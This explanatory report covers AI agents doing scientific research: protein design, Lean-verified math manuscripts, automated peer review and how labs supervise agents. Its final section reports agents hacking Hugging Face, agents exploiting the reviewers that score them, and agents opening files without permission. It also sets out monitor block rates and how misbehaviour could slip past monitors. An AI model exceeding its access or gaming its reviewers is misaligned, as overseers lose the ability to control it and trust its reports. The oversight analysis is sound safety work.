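Anthropic's 2026 protein campaign, like the biology team, aimed to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target. Many medicines work this way. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview worked on 16 targets in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. They decided which part of each target to aim for, ran specialised design software and submitted 30 designs per target. Two outside companies then spent weeks making and testing the designs, without knowing which model had produced them.

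Of 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound to their target, about twice the usual rate of 10 to 15%. The best comparison with people is on RBX1, the target in an earlier open competition. Of Claude's 90 designs for RBX1, 28 bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. Claude's strongest design also bound more tightly than the winning entry when the same laboratory measured both.

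The companies could not confirm that any of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it, although one gave a weak signal that they could reproduce. Anthropic suggests that the protein's smooth, water-loving surface gives a binder little to hold on to. Another target, a form of the protein GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to the sensors during testing, which left 120 designs without usable results.

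These two failures mean different things. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that a protein already known to bind to maltose-binding protein bound to it in the same test. The test therefore worked, and the problem was with the designs. In the GDF-8 test, good designs might have looked the same as bad ones. An agent that recorded both failures as "no binding" would learn something false about GDF-8 and might abandon designs that work.

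Claude made the design decisions without help, but people had written about 16,000 words of instructions on how to run such a campaign and revised them over several trial runs. They also chose the targets, many of which other researchers had studied extensively, and ordered the tests. Anthropic has since reported a success rate of nearly 50% for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in *Made with Fable 5.1*. That result covers 12 targets instead of 15, so part of the improvement could come from easier targets.

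Automated laboratories can also misidentify what they make. In 2023, a *Nature* paper reported that A-Lab in Berkeley, California, had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. The paper was later corrected after outside researchers questioned the materials, as Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts.

### What a protocol leaves out

A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge who led the development of Adam, argues that protocols written by AI look complete but often prove unreliable in practice. 张 reports that King compares the problem to an inexperienced cook who follows a soufflé recipe and still can't get the soufflé to rise. The cook lacks tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and often can't put into words. An experienced scientist who reads "mix gently" in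 a protocol knows how gently, what the liquid should look like afterwards and when to start again.

In July 2026 Biomni, a research agent from the company Phylo, planned an experiment to insert a short piece of DNA into a larger ring of DNA, from the design of the pieces to the final check, and left only the bench work to people. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that experts rated Biomni's protocols for copying DNA about 4.5 out of 5 in ten tests, about as high as experts' own protocols and higher than trainees'. But King doubts whether such protocols work at the bench, and a reader's rating can't show that. A laboratory did produce the intended DNA from one of the protocols, which is better evidence against King's view but only one case. A proper test would compare how often AI and human protocols work when several technicians follow them without knowing which are which.

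Agents have some practical knowledge. AutoDNA's agent, for example, knew to close the tubes. They are weaker at recognising physical problems. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used Claude to measure protein in samples, some samples foamed and caused errors. A person at the bench might have seen the foam immediately, but Claude treated the errors as software bugs until the researchers pointed out that the cause was physical.

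Anthropic's 16,000 words of instructions suggest that people can write down at least some tacit knowledge. But most of them covered computer work, where it is easier to describe every action. How a cell culture looks the day before it dies may be easier to teach with video than with text.

### Common interfaces for instruments

Each laboratory instrument tends to have its own software, and specialists can take weeks or months to connect several instruments. Anthropic is testing a common interface, the Model Hardware Standard, with a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. It gives every device the same basic commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Users can also add plain-language notes with information that isn't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The software turns these notes into a reference file for an AI agent and includes the device's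 safety limits in the file.

Anthropic says this cuts the connection work to hours or minutes. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used the standard to control instruments on three incompatible computers and ran a series of drug-dose tests about three times as fast as before. The notes also preserve some knowledge that would otherwise be lost when an experienced technician leaves.

The standard only partly answers King's objection, because users have to know what to write down. It also doesn't yet work with equipment that has no programming interface, and connecting an instrument doesn't teach an agent to recognise foam.

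More experiments would be worth automating if equipment were easier to connect. Suppose a robot takes 40 hours to set up and saves 4 hours each time the experiment runs. It saves time overall only after ten runs. If a common interface cut the set-up to 2 hours, the robot would save time on the first run. But some experiments will still involve an unusual sample or a movement the robot can't make. In R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, Singhal of the laboratory software company Benchling says there are so many one-off experiments that he doesn't expect people ever to leave the laboratory completely.

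Ordinary laboratories are also well behind these demonstrations. R&D World reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, where scientists handle chemicals and living material.

### A hundred times more proposals

AI can make proposals much easier to generate without increasing the number that a laboratory can test. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

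Suppose the biology team can test 100 proteins a month at $200 each. A specialist's designs cost $100 each, and 15% of them bind. Agents then produce equally good designs for $1 each. The team still spends $10,000 a month on designs, but now gets 10,000 of them and has to choose which 100 to test.

| Arrangement | Designs | Tests | Share that bind | Binders found | Cost per binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
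| Specialist | 100 | 100 | 15% | 15 | $2,000 |
| Agents, designs chosen at random | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 15 | $2,000 |
| Agents, choice doubles the success rate | 10,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 | $1,000 |
| The same, with twice as many tests | 10,000 | 200 | 30% | 60 | $833 |
| Agents, perfect choice | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 100 | $300 |

If the agents can't tell good designs from bad ones, making designs a hundred times cheaper helps only if the team cuts its design budget. Even if the agents chose perfectly, the team would find only 6.7 times as many binders. About 1,500 of the 10,000 designs would bind, but the team can't find most of them without more tests.

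Anthropic's campaign suggests that agents can choose better than at random. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all designs. Mythos Preview also had a higher success rate when it worked on one target at a time (35%, with a computing budget of about $333 per design) than when it worked on 14 at once (27%, with $119 per design), although the two sets of targets weren't identical. A team that can run only 100 tests may do best to buy fewer, more expensive designs.

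Test capacity can grow too. Manifold Bio, a biotechnology company, says it tested a million protein designs against 127 targets in a single experiment. This works for measuring binding because many proteins can share one test. Researchers can't combine tests of how drugs affect ageing mice in the same way, because each drug needs its own mice.

Running more tests at once also doesn't make each test faster. If designing takes two weeks and testing takes four, the team can complete almost nine rounds a year. If designing were instant, the team could complete 13, because each test would still take four weeks. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit.

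### Working without people in the laboratory

An automated researcher would need to know whether an experiment had physically worked before drawing a conclusion. Cameras and sensors could help it detect foam, clumps and empty wells. It would also need to include a sample with a known result in every batch, as the testing companies did for maltose-binding protein, and discard the batch if that sample failed. Some of the companies' own control samples didn't work, so it would also need to be able to leave a question open.

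An automated researcher would have to treat irreversible steps differently from code. Before using a rare sample, it could rehearse the procedure with coloured water or a cheap substitute, keep part of the sample in reserve, and ask for approval if a mistake would be serious. In a closed loop with only six rounds, it would need to choose experiments it can learn from even if they fail, because it would have few chances to correct a bad plan.

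Even the most automated laboratories still need people for work such as restocking chemicals, clearing blockages and repairing machines. A robot that could do all of this in an ordinary laboratory would have to handle thousands of objects that were not designed for robots. Until such robots exist, an automated researcher could run a whole project by hiring people or sending its experiments to outside companies, but its pace would depend on how quickly they worked and how well it had explained what they should do.

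## Checking the results

The companies that tested Claude's protein designs could check their equipment by testing a protein already known to bind. Few research results come with a control like that. If an agent gives the arithmetic team a paper claiming that worked solutions teach a model arithmetic better than bare answers, the team has no known correct result to compare it with.

The team has four separate questions to ask about the paper, which could pass on one and fail on the others:

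| Question | In the arithmetic project | What software can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result correct? | Did the two models really get the scores in the paper? | Rerun the code or, in mathematics, check a formal proof completely |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | Could the longer text explain the difference? | Find many faults, but often misjudge which ones matter |
| Is it new and important? | Has someone already shown this, and would it change how anyone trains a model? | Search for earlier work, but only guess at importance |
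| Does anyone understand it? | Can the team explain why worked solutions help and predict when they won't? | Draft an explanation, which a person still has to learn from |

Mathematics is the field where software answers the first question best, and also where people have argued most about the last.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

An ordinary mathematical paper leaves out steps that a specialist can fill in, and those missing steps can contain mistakes. OpenAI attempted ten research problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

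To prove a theorem in Lean, the author writes the theorem, the definitions it uses and every step of the argument as code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, the definitions and a few basic axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, and the author hasn't added extra axioms or marked a step as unfinished, the theorem is almost certainly true as written. This holds whether a professor or an agent wrote the proof. Hartnett calls these assurances "ironclad" in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

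Lean's assurance covers only the theorem in the code, which may not be the one the author intended. For example, the Erdős conjecture that GPT-6 Astra disproved sets a minimum of c × 2ⁿ for the largest number in certain sets of n numbers, where c is some fixed number greater than zero. If someone forgot to type "greater than zero" into Lean, an agent could set c to zero, prove in one line that the largest number is at least zero, and appear to have proved the false conjecture.

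Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Lean will accept any theorem about even prime numbers above 2, because there are none. In a research paper, the contradiction could be spread over several definitions, which would make it much harder to see. Familiar symbols can also have unfamiliar meanings. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the natural numbers, which have no negatives.

Someone therefore has to compare the theorem and its definitions with the claim in the paper. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, since a theorem that takes 20 lines to state may take thousands to prove. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and software checks the solutions. Problems are preferred if they need at most about a page of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. In newer areas of mathematics the definitions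 can be much longer, and checking them takes a specialist.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the claimed solutions cover about 9% of the problems. Most results came from a single fixed procedure that used about as much computing power per result as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

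Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives the number as 300, which agrees if each manuscript has one main result. Readers have to rely on the written argument for the other 420 or so, and OpenAI warned that some of these could have problems.

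Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day of releasing them. It also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean would catch a sign error that broke a proof. The mathematician Alex Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to a Retraction Watch quote in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

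By late November, the reported number of withdrawals was still three. That is 0.4% of the release, but the true error rate is unknown because specialists have so far examined only part of the material. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT is concerned about the proofs that lack a Lean version. He told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If 5% of the manuscripts without a Lean version had a serious error, there would be about 21 bad manuscripts. Any one of the manuscripts in this group would probably be sound, but a reader who relied on 20 of them would have a 64% chance of relying on at least one bad proof.

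Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, so that mathematicians can see which kinds it can't do. OpenAI gave only the number of problems tried. Some of the questions are so specialised that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

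### Correct but not new

A Lean proof doesn't show that a theorem is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, corrected him (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found solutions in papers Bloom had missed, and he lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't know of a solution.

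A subtler case followed in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. OpenAI said at first that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The Lean proofs didn't help resolve this dispute, because they don't record where an idea came from. Researchers also found results in the October release that others had already proved.

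Agents can do much of the search for earlier work. The GPT-5 result that was mistaken for a breakthrough came from a successful literature search. But a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a match, since the same theorem may exist in another field under a different name.

Importance is harder to check. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told New Scientist that he had looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a more favourable X post by Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a person who had proved the release's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win an instant Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Both could be right, since a large release can contain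 one outstanding result and hundreds that few people need.

Judging whether a result is important can take decades. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the planets was at first less accurate than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced. A reviewer who compared only the two models' predictions would have rejected it.

### The argument over understanding

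The mathematicians' best-known protest came before the October release. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that thousands of agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the letter appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the 25.

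The letter describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the letter's warning that mass-producing true-or-false statements "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". The signatories also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They accept that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study, but say the outcome depends on the people who control it.

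In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on 9 September, Tao compares good open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than it can renew. He says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas secret. Tao wrote this just after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes problem and copying his approach after word of his research had spread. OpenAI denied having had access to his work.

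Tao also argues that working slowly through a proof helps people build expertise, discover new questions and record which approaches fail. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises his view that an AI proof can go straight from the hypothesis to the result without any of this. He suggests separate places for AI proofs, including libraries of rough ones that people then refine. Bumiller's *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* reports that by October Tao was more worried about young mathematicians, who could lose years of work, and about companies using mathematics mainly to test their models.

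In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the letter. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He writes that it may take many people to interpret an AI proof, as it does for some human proofs.

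Nguyen is right that people can come to understand a proof after a machine has found it, but the number of proofs makes this difficult. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, reading them all would take about 30 working years. Many may not be worth the time, but someone has to work out which. The manuscripts can also be hard to follow. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in The Conversation that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

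OpenAI has replied mainly by changing how it publishes. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study and released estimates of the computing power used, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It keeps earlier versions of corrected manuscripts public. It has also promised money for workshops where mathematicians can study the results and, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, better citations and clearer writing. It didn't release the prompts or the model's name, although the group had recommended disclosing both.

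The group stressed that its advice was not an endorsement of the results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group called publication a first step towards human understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, was much harsher. In The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association points out that the group's first recommendation was not to try advanced problems on internal models. The group feared a two-tier system in which companies leave other mathematicians behind.

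OpenAI's changes partly address the letter's complaint about hasty write-ups. The mathematician Hector Pasten noticed that the October papers he looked at cited other people's work better. The changes don't address Tao's objection, because even a clearer paper leaves one fewer open problem for people to learn from.

How much it matters that nobody understands a proof depends on what the proof is for. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always finishes can rely on a Lean proof that nobody understands. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that human understanding is the goal of mathematical research, and by that standard a proof that nobody can explain leaves the work unfinished.

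### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

Tao has also proposed a rule of thumb that the amount of automation a field can use before the output becomes "slop" is roughly proportional to how strict its checks are (quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*). Most fields have no check as strict as Lean and rely on peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and recommend whether to publish it.

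The best-known attempt to get an AI paper through peer review is The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities. It searches the literature, proposes ideas, writes and runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. The first version modified experiment code that people had written. The second version starts from a broad topic, writes its own code and explores several lines of experiment at once, while a model that can read images checks the figures.

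With the organisers' permission, the developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one paper scored an average of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two papers fell below the threshold, and none of the three came close to the standard of the main conference.

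The system can run from start to finish alone, but for these papers people picked the most promising work at each major stage. If they picked the best of four options at each of three stages, for example, the final paper would be one of 64 that the system could have written. The workshop result therefore doesn't show how often the system would succeed alone.

Passing review also doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers usually judge the text and seldom rerun the experiments. Common failures of The AI Scientist include incorrect code and invented citations. A careful reader can catch an invented citation but may find no sign in the paper that the code was wrong.

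### What 69% accuracy means

The developers also built an automated reviewer to assess more papers than people had time to read. A language model writes five independent reviews, and a final model combines them into one decision, as a senior reviewer would at a conference. The automated reviewer predicted the conference's decisions on real ICLR submissions with a balanced accuracy of 69%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. In a comparable study, human reviewers agreed with each other at a rate of 66% on this measure.

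Even so, most of the papers such a reviewer accepts could be bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are good, and the reviewer judges 69% of the good papers and 69% of the bad ones correctly. It accepts 69 of the good papers and 279 (31%) of the 900 bad ones. Only about 20% of the 348 accepted papers are good.

| Good papers | All papers | Accuracy | Accepted | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
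| 100 | 1,000 | 69% | 348 | 20% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 69% | 424 | 49% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 69% | 1,588 | 4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 180 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99% | 108 | 92% |

The third row is the most worrying if agents make papers easy to write. The reviewer is as accurate as before and the number of good papers hasn't changed, but almost all accepted papers are now bad.

The automated reviewer is still useful for deciding what to read first. In the first row, 20% of the accepted papers are good, compared with 5% of the rejected ones. If a second review made mistakes unrelated to those of the first, about 36% of the papers accepted by both would be good. Two copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

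The developers used this reviewer to compare papers that The AI Scientist wrote with different models, and found that newer models produced higher-rated papers. The trend is probably real, but some of the improvement may be in the prose, because newer models also write better and the reviewer is given only the paper.

### Why peer review is a weak test

Matching human reviewers is a modest achievement, because they often disagree with each other. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, each of which accepted a little over a fifth. The committees disagreed on about 26% of the papers, and each rejected more than half of those the other accepted. If both had decided at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

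The committees did better than chance, probably because they could agree on the weakest papers. But one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is better than others near the threshold, which is roughly where the AI Scientist's workshop paper was.

Reviewers also have more to read. NeurIPS received about 1,700 submissions in 2014 and more than 21,000 in 2025. If reviewers spend less time on each paper as a result, their accuracy falls while the share of good papers may also be falling.

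Even a reviewer with unlimited time can't see the experiments that a paper leaves out. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes to a training method, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent's paper describes only that one, the reviewer reads about a single successful experiment with sound statistics, while the other 19 are in the agent's logs.

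### Checking the code and the logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two open-source AI scientist systems for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and picking which results to report after seeing them. They found several of these faults, which were much easier to detect with the code and logs than from the generated paper alone. They recommend that journals and conferences require code and logs for AI-generated research.

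Automated research can leave a more complete record than human research, because an agent's software can save every command and result. A person's notebook rarely includes the ideas they dropped in conversation. But the logs of a long project contain far more than anyone can read, and the important decisions are hard to find in them.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who use agents almost every day. Their agents typically ran for a few hours, and some ran for more than 19. Most interviewees then spent one to two hours, or longer, working out what the agent had done. One researcher spent 30 minutes to an hour reading after a run of 5 to 30 minutes. Several had built their own aids, such as a file of the project's goals that the agent had to consult at every review.

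Suh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks an agent why step-by-step reasoning helps models on some benchmarks and not others. By the next morning, the agent has run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and chosen a scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers. Either choice could change the conclusion. The researcher could ask the agent about these choices, but only after suspecting that it had made them.

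Atlas, the system that Suh and colleagues built, displays such a run as a tree. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, its reasons, and the files each direction produced. The researcher can view the same files in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph that links papers to hypotheses and experiments. The researcher can also trace any finding back to the decision that led to it, and from there to the original goal.

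Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file list. Both included the complete transcript. The researchers said that they understood the agent's decisions and results better with Atlas, and that the work was much less tiring. But people can feel that they understand a run and still miss a mistake in it. A stricter test would be to plant errors in several runs and count how many of those errors people find with each tool.

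### A checking procedure in order of cost

Quick checks should come first, because a paper that fails one doesn't need the slower ones. A team might work through the following steps for a computational project. The times are rough guesses.

| Step | What to do | A person's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have a program check that every citation exists, every number matches the logs and any Lean proof compiles without gaps or extra axioms | Minutes |
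| 2 | Compare the main claim with the original question and, for a Lean proof, with the formal theorem and its definitions | Up to an hour |
| 3 | Count the attempts in the logs, including those the paper leaves out | Up to an hour |
| 4 | Have an agent search for earlier work under several names, then read the closest matches | About an hour |
| 5 | Have a different model rerun the main result from the original data and list its objections | An hour or two |
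| 6 | Inspect the decisions that could reverse the conclusion, such as the choice of data and scoring rule | A few hours |
| 7 | Repeat the experiment with new data and newly written code | Days |
| 8 | Ask a specialist to explain the result and use it on another problem | Days to weeks |

Screening papers before a full review can save a lot of time. If a specialist needs ten hours for each of 100 papers, reviewing them all takes 1,000 hours. If a 15-minute check of each paper rules out 60 of them first, the total falls to 425 hours.

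The first four steps would have caught several of the problems in this section, such as the missing citations and the Erdős problems that were already solved. The sign error might have survived until step 5, because the manuscript's argument looked complete. Step 5 is less reliable than it looks if the second model tends to miss the same errors as the first. A team can measure its reliability by giving the reviewing model papers with known errors and counting how many errors it finds.

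How many of the steps to carry out depends on who will rely on the result. For a small change to a training program, the first three may be enough. A finding that ten other projects will build on deserves all eight, because an error would spread to all ten projects. An error in one of OpenAI's manuscripts spread to two others this way. Grading by a paper's original authors, as in the shadow evaluations, is an unusually good version of step 8, but such authors are hard to find.

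### Checking without people

In mathematics, an automated researcher could already check its own proofs. It would also need a reliable way to check that its formal theorems match the intended ones. A second system could translate each formal theorem back into ordinary language without seeing the paper, and a third could compare the translation with the intended theorem. The researcher could also test its definitions on easy cases. For example, trying c = 0 in the Erdős conjecture would show that something was missing.

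In experimental fields, an automated researcher would need a much more accurate reviewer than one that is right 69% of the time, especially if most of the researcher's papers were bad. The reviewer would have to check the logs as well as the paper, and make different mistakes from the researcher. Training the researcher to satisfy the reviewer could make the reviewer less reliable, since agents learn to exploit whatever scores them. People would still need to test the reviewer regularly on errors that neither system had seen.

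An automated researcher could judge whether a result is new by searching the literature, and whether it is important by predicting who would use it. It could check that prediction only after other researchers had used the result or ignored it, possibly years later.

The answer to the fourth question depends on the purpose of the research. If another machine will use the result, that machine can test it by using it. If the purpose is for people to understand something, an automated researcher can't finish the job alone, however good its explanations are, because a person has to read the explanation and then use it to solve a new problem.

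## Supervising the agents, taking responsibility and training scientists

Even after a result passes every check, someone may still have to make decisions, such as whether to pay for a larger experiment or stop the project. People make these decisions partly because they are better at them than today's agents, and partly because funders, colleagues and courts need to know who decided and who is accountable. A better model could take over work that people keep only because they do it better, but skill alone wouldn't give it the right to spend a hospital's money.

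### Ability and authority

The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* lists five roles that people may keep for a while: setting directions, turning vague questions into precise ones, doing experiments by hand, confirming that the evidence supports the conclusions, and picking out the research worth reading. Each role would end at a different point. For example, people would do experiments until robots were better at them, and would judge the quality of research until readers trusted AI more than other people.

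All five roles depend on skill or trust. Some decisions also depend on authority:

| Decision | What an agent could do | Why a person or institution may still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money and computing power | Predict what each project would achieve | The funders bear the losses and may disagree about what to value |
| Approving a risky experiment | Estimate the danger and suggest precautions | The experiment could harm people who had no say in it |
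| Stopping a project | Notice that the project is failing | The system running a project shouldn't be the only one able to end it |
| Signing a paper | Write the paper and check the numbers | Readers need someone who will correct errors and face the consequences of misconduct |

For example, in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research needs people more than computers. An agent might accurately predict how many more problems the company would find if it doubled safety's share, but that prediction wouldn't determine how much risk the company should be allowed to take on everyone else's behalf.

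Some decisions may not be a company's to make, such as whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems that then do the same. OpenAI writes that this decision must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

Supervising an agent often takes both ability and authority. A researcher who reviews an agent's plan for a risky experiment may spot a danger the agent missed, and also gives permission to go ahead. If agents became better at spotting dangers, the researcher's check would add little, but their permission would still matter because it establishes who has to explain the experiment if something goes wrong.

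### How much of the agents' work people see

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced its automation index, gives unusually detailed figures on how the company supervises its agents. About 30,000 agents are at work at any one time, and the company relies on an automated monitor to check every action before an agent can carry it out. Mint reports that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions, or nearly 700 a day.

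A second system examines transcripts, the records of what agents did, after the work has taken place. This lets it look for problems that develop gradually or involve several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. Business Today gives the share of flagged transcripts as one to two per 1,000, from which we can calculate the total:

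| Stage | Transcripts per week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50 to 100 million | 100% |
| Flagged for automated review | About 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Sent to people | About 50 | One in 1 to 2 million |

People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts through this system. Researchers also read what their own agents produce, but a researcher who is checking whether an experiment worked may not notice that the agent opened a file it had no permission to read.

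If each case takes an hour, 50 cases would take one person a little over a working week. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 2,500 people. Anthropic could afford to have people read several times as many cases as they do now, but most of the checking would still have to be automatic.

The published figures don't show how many problems the monitors miss. A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is too lenient. If one decision in 100,000 were harmful, a billion decisions would include 10,000 harmful ones, and a monitor that caught 90% of them would miss 1,000.

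Reading a random sample of transcripts helps only with common problems. If staff read 300 random transcripts and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all transcripts contain a serious problem. With 50 million transcripts, that could still mean almost 500,000 with serious problems. To check for rare problems, staff could have agents attempt forbidden actions in an isolated copy of the system and count how many the monitor catches. Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the staged kind, so this test would probably overstate the share the monitor catches in practice.

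Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Incidents like this are a good reason to limit what agents can reach as well as monitor what they do. An agent without internet access can't attack another company's computers, even if the monitor fails.

Outsiders also need a way to check the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report and draws on data Anthropic has not made public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

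Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. This compromise is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing, though they can still lose important details. Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions in METR's separate report on the company's pace limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

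In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep up as it accelerates, and they propose metrics to track this. One simple figure a company could publish is how many hours its staff spend reviewing agents' work for every thousand hours the agents run. If that number halved each year, outsiders would know to ask what had replaced the reviews.

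### When approval means something

In *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), two British university leaders, argue that a person has to answer for the consequences of a language model's work because the model can't. They expect this need to grow as models become more powerful. They write that full automation of discovery may be possible in narrow cases but is not desirable as a general approach.

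In the newspaper commentary *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) argues that it does not. He says a result is hard to evaluate, attribute or trust if nobody can see how the system reached it, and people may report it without its uncertainties. He would have AI check and strengthen people's research, reversing the usual arrangement in which people check AI's research.

Hosseini also points out that claims of lower costs often leave out the people who oversee the work. The objection is fair, since ten hours of review can remove much of the gain from a fast agent. He is less convincing when he argues that science doesn't need the extra speed, using the example of climate change, where he thinks we already know enough to act. But patients with a rare disease may have no treatment because research on it was never worth the cost, and The Transmitter's essay suggests that cheaper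 research could change this.

Making a person formally responsible achieves little if that person can't follow the work. Suppose a supervisor spends eight hours a day on 60 requests from agents, or eight minutes on each. If faster agents send 600, the supervisor has 48 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. One employee whom Anthropic quotes describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

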